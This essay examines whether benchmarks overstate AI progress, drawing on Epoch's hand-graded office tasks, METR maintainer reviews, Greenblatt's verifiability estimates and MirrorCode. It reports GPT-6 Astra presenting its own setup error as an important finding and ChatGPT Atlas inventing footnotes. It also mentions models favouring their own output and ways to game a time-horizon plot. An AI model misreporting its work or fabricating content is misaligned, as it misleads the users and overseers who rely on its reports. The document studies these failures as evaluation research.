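Code review works because software projects already have maintainers and a procedure for judging contributions. Epoch AI has applied the same idea to its own office work, where its staff know which results are acceptable.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks to AI agents. Ho argues that benchmark makers want tests they can run quickly and often, which limits them to clean tasks with clear endpoints. The alternative is to take tasks that people do at work, judge the results by hand and repeat the exercise as models improve. Such judgments are less rigorous, but they cover work that benchmarks leave out.

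Ho's main example is GDPval. Models matched professionals on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. This gap is hard to blame on automatic grading, because GDPval uses trained human graders. If its scores are misleading, the more likely cause is that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The economic effects may also be small because companies are slow to adopt new tools.

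All three of Ho's attempts failed, in February 2026, in quite different ways:

- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original, and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a forecasting survey, using the survey's data. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. It added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and Ho would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.
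- ChatGPT Atlas had to move an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. It copied the main text and invented the footnotes.

Ho found the article easier to do than the website but expected AI to take longer to master it, with an even chance by about the end of 2028 for the article and late 2027 for the website. One reason is that good writing is hard to measure, which fits verifier's law. The other is that there is more money in coding. The United States has around 1.7 million software engineers, with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 people in writing jobs, with median pay of roughly $70,000. Laboratories would therefore have a reason to put coding first even if both were equally easy to grade.

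In October 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

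Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and that their work met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of the results. A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job, because it may have met the easier requirements and missed the important ones.

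This kind of work is difficult to grade with a program, as one failure shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed it, but someone who understood the question would see that the finding came from a mistake in the setup.

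Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. The thesis predicts this, though well-defined tasks may just be easier for anyone who lacks experience of the organisation. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models succeed at them keeps the average score down, so the 65% describes the work that remains hard.

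### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

In the next round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, including newer ones, on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, though the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

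Two Claude models matched the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If an AI reviewer with this preference replaced unit tests, it would pass work with the same weaknesses as its own.

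Comparing each company's models over time comes closer to measuring how much benchmarks exaggerate progress than the 17-point difference does, because that difference is between two companies' models. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and both scored 65% on Epoch's hand-graded tasks. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies' models gained several points on the index, but on the hand-graded tasks Anthropic's gained 17 points while OpenAI's score didn't change.

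If the two rounds are comparable, the same rise on benchmarks can come with a large improvement in real work or with none. But the sample is small. Suppose a model's score on one task varies by 20 points from attempt to attempt. With one attempt at each of 11 tasks, its average would vary by about 6 points (20/√11), and the difference between two models by about 8.5. A 17-point lead is twice that, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

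The ranking of the two models also depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore best read as applying to Epoch's own research, writing and design work.

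Human graders have also recorded progress. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. No automatic grader is involved, so none can have inflated the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's projects were acceptable, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

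### Noise, prompting and missing context

Noise in reviewers' decisions is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap in METR's study. The 68% baseline is meant to remove this noise, but it is based on only 47 changes, and the published standard errors don't include its uncertainty. The usual formula for a proportion gives a range of about 55% to 81% for the true baseline. The average gap would be substantial at either end of that range, about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%.

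Dividing by 0.68 also corrects only for good changes that reviewers wrongly reject, so it may overstate how many passing AI changes are acceptable. If reviewers wrongly accept 10% of bad changes, for example, the acceptable share is about 51%, compared with 58% under METR's method.

A looser standard, which counts changes that reviewers rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, gives another check on noise. About 85% of the human changes met it, so reviewers agreed much more about progress than about the final decision. By this standard, the models' results were 23.8 points below the automatic score, and about 18 points below after dividing them by 85%. Disagreement over finishing touches probably explains some of the original gap, but most of it remains.

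The maintainers may have guessed which changes came from AI, because the human changes were already part of the projects and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. A reviewer who distrusts AI might then have judged the AI changes more harshly. Seeing the same task repeatedly doesn't seem to have affected the reviews, since acceptance rates didn't change noticeably between earlier and later batches.

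Overly strict tests could make the gap look too large, because METR counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable. When METR had maintainers check 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, they found a valid change for only one task. But METR didn't choose those changes at random, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified found many more unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that fairer tests would add at most about 45 passes per 500 tasks, or 9 percentage points. If maintainers accepted 58% of those, the gap would shrink by about 5 points, from 24 to 19.

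Weak prompting is a more serious possibility. Nobody told the models to satisfy a maintainer, and each had one attempt with no feedback. The human changes in the baseline had usually been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and expects better prompts to fix many of the problems with style and standards. If adding one sentence to the prompt closed the gap, the models would lack little ability, but the benchmark would still overstate what a user gets without that sentence.

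Ho's article was still unusable after 40 comments, which suggests that feedback doesn't always help. But that was one article by one model, which newer models have since overtaken. A proper test would give current models the project's contributor guide and one round of a maintainer's comments, then count how many of the rejected changes become acceptable.

Missing context is harder to separate from missing skill. A maintainer knows unwritten conventions built up over years, and a talented newcomer would break some of them too. Epoch reduced this problem by giving models what a new employee would receive. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. But Epoch's standard is strict, and a new employee's first draft would probably fall short of 100% too, since METR's reviewers rejected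 almost a third of human work that their own projects had already accepted. If graders scored such drafts without knowing who made them, the models' 65% and 82% would be easier to interpret.

### Connecting the gap to training

The maintainers' verdicts and Epoch's scores, like the audits, don't show where a weakness came from. A model may write clumsy code because its training rewarded any change that passed the tests, because its pretraining text contained clumsy code, or because it had no reason to think style mattered.

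To separate these causes, researchers could start with several copies of one open model and give each the same number of training attempts, with the first two practising on the same coding tasks:

- One copy earns its reward from unit tests alone.
- Another earns it from the tests plus a score for quality, which a reward model has learned from maintainers' past decisions.
- A third gets the same amount of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics.

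At several points during training, all the copies would attempt tasks from projects that none of them had practised on. Both the tests and maintainers would grade the results. The maintainers wouldn't know which copy wrote each change, and they would also grade human changes as a baseline. If training on tests causes the gap, it should widen during training for the copy that learned from tests alone, and widen less for the copy with the quality score. If the gap is just as large after mathematics training, something else is causing it. Another run with a prompt that asks for code fit to merge would show how much of the gap comes from habit.

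Such a study would need many more reviews than METR had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40% among passing changes, researchers would need almost 400 reviews for each copy at each point they compare. METR had between 30 and 63 per model, enough to establish a gap of 24 points but not to tell whether it is growing.

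## Comparisons of frontier models across kinds of work

If automatic graders shape what models can do, today's models should be stronger at work that is easy to check. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that models' 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on one class of software engineering (SWE) task than on METR's task suite. Tasks in this class are easy and cheap to check, and they need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

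### A horizon 20 times longer

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR pays skilled people to do most of these tasks and records how long each one takes. If a model's horizon on this suite is 8 hours, a factor of 20 makes it 160 hours on the easily checked tasks, or about a month of full-time work. Greenblatt's range for March 2026 was a month to several years.

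Greenblatt also thinks the time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these guesses imply that the horizon on easily checked tasks is 40 to 60 times longer than on the internal tasks.

The factor of 20 is an informed estimate. Greenblatt had previously expected a factor of 4 and considers more than 100 plausible. The evidence was a handful of demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, some cybersecurity results and Greenblatt's own trials. In two of those trials, AI agents worked on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. After an hour or two of written guidance from Greenblatt, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing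 features and low-quality code. Greenblatt didn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can repeat the trials.

METR's estimates are uncertain too. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In March METR explained that the types of task that happen to be common at each length often shift its estimates by a factor of two in either direction, which alone could turn a figure of 20 into 10 or 40.

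A large ratio also doesn't show that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress. Suppose a model's horizon is 1 hour in one domain and 20 hours in another, and both double three times. The horizons become 8 and 160 hours, and the ratio is still 20. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains, though with different horizons. Benchmarks would exaggerate progress measured in doublings only if the ratio grew. Greenblatt thinks it is growing. In this view, each doubling on the tasks that are easy to check comes faster than the last, while models' judgment in less clear-cut situations improves much more slowly. But that is an impression from working with the models, and nobody has measured it.

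### Training and self-checking

Greenblatt gives two reasons why it helps when a model's work is easy to check. First, a company can use the checks as training rewards and to measure whether its next model is better. Second, a model can test its own work as it goes. When asked to write a large program, it can first write tests, then run them, fix whatever fails and keep going until its budget runs out. Several copies of the model can write tests separately, so that one copy's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project.

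Self-checking can matter a lot on a long task. Suppose a project has 50 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result.

- With no checks, it finishes the project correctly 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).
- If it notices every mistake and tries the step once more, the figure is 88% (0.9975⁵⁰).
- If it notices only half of its mistakes, the figure is 26% (0.97375⁵⁰).

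The model is equally skilled at each step in all three cases. The longer the project, the more the result depends on how many mistakes the model can find.

Self-checking is a real ability, and it doesn't inflate a score. A customer gets a better program when the model tests it, and the model can also check its work on tasks that no laboratory has used for training or turned into a benchmark. In the inflation formula, self-checking raises *g*, the true gain on gradable work, and adds nothing to the grader gap or the exposure gain. But it widens the domain gap, so a reader who takes a coding score as a sign of progress in legal work will still be misled.

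Tasks that a laboratory can grade but the model can't easily check help separate the effects of training from those of self-checking. A competition problem with a hidden answer key is roughly such a task, since training can help but the model has no tests to run. Greenblatt's impression is that models are much better at tasks they can check themselves than at these, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If so, most of the unevenness comes from self-checking, and the overlap between training graders and benchmark graders explains less of it than the thesis suggests. This comparison is probably the most important claim in Greenblatt's argument for the thesis, but no measurements are offered for it.

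Easy checking may also help by making a big project easier to split up. One reader of the estimate pointed out that someone with a few days to spare could pick a failing test, find out what the program should do, make the repair and leave. Many such people, one after another, could rebuild a large program without any of them doing a month-long task. If the horizon is measured by how long each person needs to stay, it might be only a few days or a week on these tasks, and Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. METR similarly counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Part of the factor of 20 may therefore come from counting all the hours in a project that people could divide into short jobs.

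### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, the benchmark in which a model rebuilds a program that it can run but not read, is a nearly ideal case for self-checking. The model can give the original program any input and compare the output with its own version's. It also gets sample tests and a tool that scores its code against them. To solve a task, the model has to pass every test, and Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so a model can't succeed by storing the expected outputs in a table.

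METR funded the MirrorCode benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) presented the first results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

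Program size still affects how well models do, even when conditions for checking their work are nearly ideal. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score at 56%, but The Decoder reported that every model failed on the most complex programs. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that the hardest ones would take a person weeks to months.

METR has suggested two explanations for why models do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite. One is that MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that the model can check its work against, and the other is that AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. These match Greenblatt's two reasons, and MirrorCode's scores can't distinguish between them. Distinguishing them will become harder, because by October 2026 *ProgramGym* (2026) had introduced training environments for reproducing programs, which let laboratories train models on the benchmark's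 type of task on a large scale.

The programs are open source, so their source code may also have been in the models' pretraining data. Epoch AI screened for this. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some that they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it therefore doesn't account for most of the result.

A small change to MirrorCode would help separate the effect of training from that of self-checking. Researchers could let a model run the original program freely but forbid it to run its own version until it submits. The model would have the same training and the same information about what the program should do, but couldn't test its work. If its score fell sharply, self-checking would explain much of its success on the standard benchmark.

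### A null result on METR's tasks

If models are best at tasks that are easy to check, they might also do better on the easier-to-check tasks within METR's suite. A researcher tested this in 2026 with METR's task data and found almost no such effect.

The researcher first had to separate the effect of checking from the effect of length, because models do worse on longer tasks. METR's curve predicts a model's success rate on a task that takes a person *t* hours as

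1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with length. With a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the predicted success rate is 50% on a 4-hour task and 25% on a 12-hour one. The researcher subtracted the actual success rate from the prediction. If the model succeeds in 5 of 6 runs at the 12-hour task, the difference, or residual, is 25 − 83 = −58 points, so the task is much easier for the model than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the residuals of four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6).

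GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and judged about 25 factors, mostly with a yes or no. They included whether an agent can easily check its own score, whether the task resembles what laboratories train on, whether it needs new ideas, and a version of Greenblatt's whole category. The researcher picked three factors in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects, one of them opposite to the expected direction. In the wider set, only whether known approaches are enough to solve the task had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant on one of three measures.

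This counts somewhat against Greenblatt's account, since the analysis directly tested a version of Greenblatt's category. But METR's suite is poorly suited to detecting the effect, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. A laboratory could therefore use almost any of them for training. The analysis could compare tasks that are easier or harder for an agent to check during the work, but not gradable work with ungradable work, because the suite has almost no ungradable tasks.

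Removing the effect of task length may also have removed part of the effect of how hard a task is to check. If the longer tasks in the suite tend to be harder to check, models will fail on them more often for both reasons, and the fitted curve will include all of those failures in the effect of length. The residuals would then look small even if difficulty of checking mattered a great deal.

Mistakes in GPT-5.4's judgments would shrink the measured effect further. Suppose half of the tasks have a property that makes them 20 points easier, and GPT-5.4 classifies 80% of the tasks in each half correctly. Then 80% of the tasks it labels as having the property do have it, but so do 20% of the tasks it labels as lacking it. The measured difference is (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 points, which is easy to miss with so few tasks and such varied results.

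The researcher still believes that models are unusually strong at some kinds of tasks, and suspects that most of the variation in performance across software tasks is explained by their similarity to training data and whether a solution can be improved in small steps. But this result makes it seem unlikely that a short list of simple properties will predict which software tasks models can do.

### Exams, proofs and pictures

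Contrasts between other benchmarks are larger but no easier to interpret. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025, according to a paper by Phan and colleagues. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. AI systems have also produced proofs of major open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. These successes fit verifier's law. The proofs also show that AI systems can solve easily checked problems that need new ideas, so Greenblatt's restriction to tasks that don't need them may be too narrow for mathematics.

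*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, fits this pattern less well. It has 544 questions that people find easy, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Answers that people can easily find are easy to check, so a lack of grading can't explain this weakness. Models may process images less well than text. The weakness is limited, since the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

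Also in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Exam scores and proofs can show progress only on verifiable tasks. To know whether the gap is growing, researchers also have to measure progress on open-ended work, and the usual way of judging such work may hide that progress.

### Progress below the pass mark

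People tend to judge open-ended work by whether they can use it. Suppose a researcher asks a model for an experimental design and rejects it because it would need major changes. The next model's design is better but still not good enough, so the researcher rejects that too. After trying several models, the researcher may conclude that models aren't improving at this kind of work, even though each design was better than the one before.

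The experiment with 14 requirements, which illustrated how a task can come to look verifiable, is the best evidence for this objection. Twelve models released over three years each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from an early AI safety paper. In the original experiment, a small neural network had to identify a handwritten digit after seeing only six pixels. Two players took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

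GPT-4 implemented neither the network nor the game correctly. The attempts by o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the lying player's turns, which turned the contest into a cooperative game. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. A pass/fail record would show years of failure followed by a sudden jump, even though the attempts had been improving during that time.

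Some arithmetic shows why a strict verdict behaves this way. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

An improvement from 70% to 80% looks tiny in the last column, whereas one from 90% to 99% looks huge. If ungradable work is now where coding was a few years ago, the gap between domains could be smaller than it seems, and it could close quickly once models reach the standard users need. On Epoch's hand-graded tasks, models similarly met most of the requirements on average but didn't reach the standard for an employee on any task.

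All-or-nothing scoring also hides progress on gradable work. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command, so the task didn't count as solved. Because this scoring hides progress on both kinds of work, it biases the comparison only if models are closer to the pass mark on one kind or if people give partial credit for only one kind.

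The experiment also covers only one task, which is mostly writing code. Someone could list 14 requirements for it because the right result was known, but nobody can write such a list for a good research idea. The experiment therefore shows that progress on ungradable work could be hidden, but not that it is. Partial progress may also be worth little to a user. In the case of the missing minus sign, nearly all of the code was right, but it no longer tested what it was meant to test.

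### Why work is hard to check

Progress on ungradable work is also hard to summarise because tasks resist grading for different reasons:

| Why it is hard to check | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A check costs too much | Whether a faster method works in a full-scale training run | More money, or reliable small-scale tests |
| The result comes late | Whether a research idea leads anywhere | Waiting, or testing models on old ideas with known results |
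| The goal is unclear | Making a product "feel simpler" | Agreeing on the goal first |
| Experts disagree | Whether a plan for AI safety research is sound | Reporting the spread of opinions |
| Many uncertain pieces must fit together | Whether a drug is worth its price | Checking the sources and each step of the argument |

The last example comes from Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026). Elicit makes AI tools for research and tries to make hard-to-check work easier to check, for instance by dividing a question into parts and tracing each claim to its source. It sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that such work is difficult but tractable. But if its approach succeeds, models will be able to check more of their own work on these questions, and self-checking will help there too.

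Progress will probably vary a great deal within ungradable work, because more money wouldn't help much where experts disagree and a clearer goal wouldn't make a training run cheaper. In the inflation formula, *u* is the average gain across all of this work, so a value of 10 points could mean that every kind gained 10, or that half gained 20 and the other half nothing. In the second case, a lawyer and a research director could have quite different experiences of the same model, and neither would learn much from the average.

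### Other explanations for the difference

Gradable work is easier to check than other work, but it also differs in several other ways, any of which could explain part of the difference in performance.

Models read vast amounts of public code and mathematics in pretraining, but much office work leaves no public record. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggested that this exposure in pretraining explains why small models improved at mathematics after training on almost anything. Greenblatt likewise thinks that taste and judgment come mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, because they don't transfer well between domains. Greenblatt also thinks pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If that is right, domains without much reinforcement learning will fall behind even if laboratories ignore benchmarks.

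Training on similar tasks can also make METR's horizons look longer. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's sources describe each task's topic, and that a laboratory could buy or generate more training tasks on the same topics. Many of the tasks that take people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity or machine learning, skills that laboratories also want their models to have for commercial reasons. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are fully public, and models usually do about as well when these are left out, but METR found that leaving them out lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Leaving out the public tasks does not reveal the effect of training on similar ones, which would raise scores on the private tasks as well.

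Commercial value is difficult to separate from ease of checking. Elicit observes that organisations like to buy things with clear, measurable payoffs. A company can tell fairly quickly whether a coding tool saves time, but it may never find out whether better strategic advice was worth the price. Laboratories may put more effort into gradable work because customers pay for it, even where training doesn't depend on grading. As Ho noted, wages for coding and writing also support this explanation.

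Task length and setting also affect how well models do. The tasks in METR's main suite are all self-contained, but METR notes that most tasks that take people months require collaboration. A model may fail at a months-long office project because it lacks contacts and background or because there is too much work, and neither reason has much to do with whether a program could grade the result. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and messy tasks tend to be hard to grade.

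Finally, gradable tasks may need fewer new ideas. Greenblatt's trials included an AI research task that was also easy to check, so they give a rough idea of how much this matters. The task was to improve something people had already optimised heavily. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, compared with months on the two software projects. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The comparison involves only three projects, and the research task left less room for improvement, but it suggests that the need for new ideas can matter as much as how easy the work is to check.

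These explanations overlap in coding, which has plenty of public data, high commercial value, convenient tests and many jobs that need no new ideas, so we can't tell from coding which of these matters most. Kinds of work that have only some of these properties are more informative. Visual puzzles are easy to check automatically, but models still make mistakes on them. Literary translation has a great deal of public text and some commercial value, but no program can reliably tell a good version from a dull one. If human readers found that successive models improved as quickly at literary translation as they do at coding, easy grading would be a much less convincing explanation for the models' strengths.
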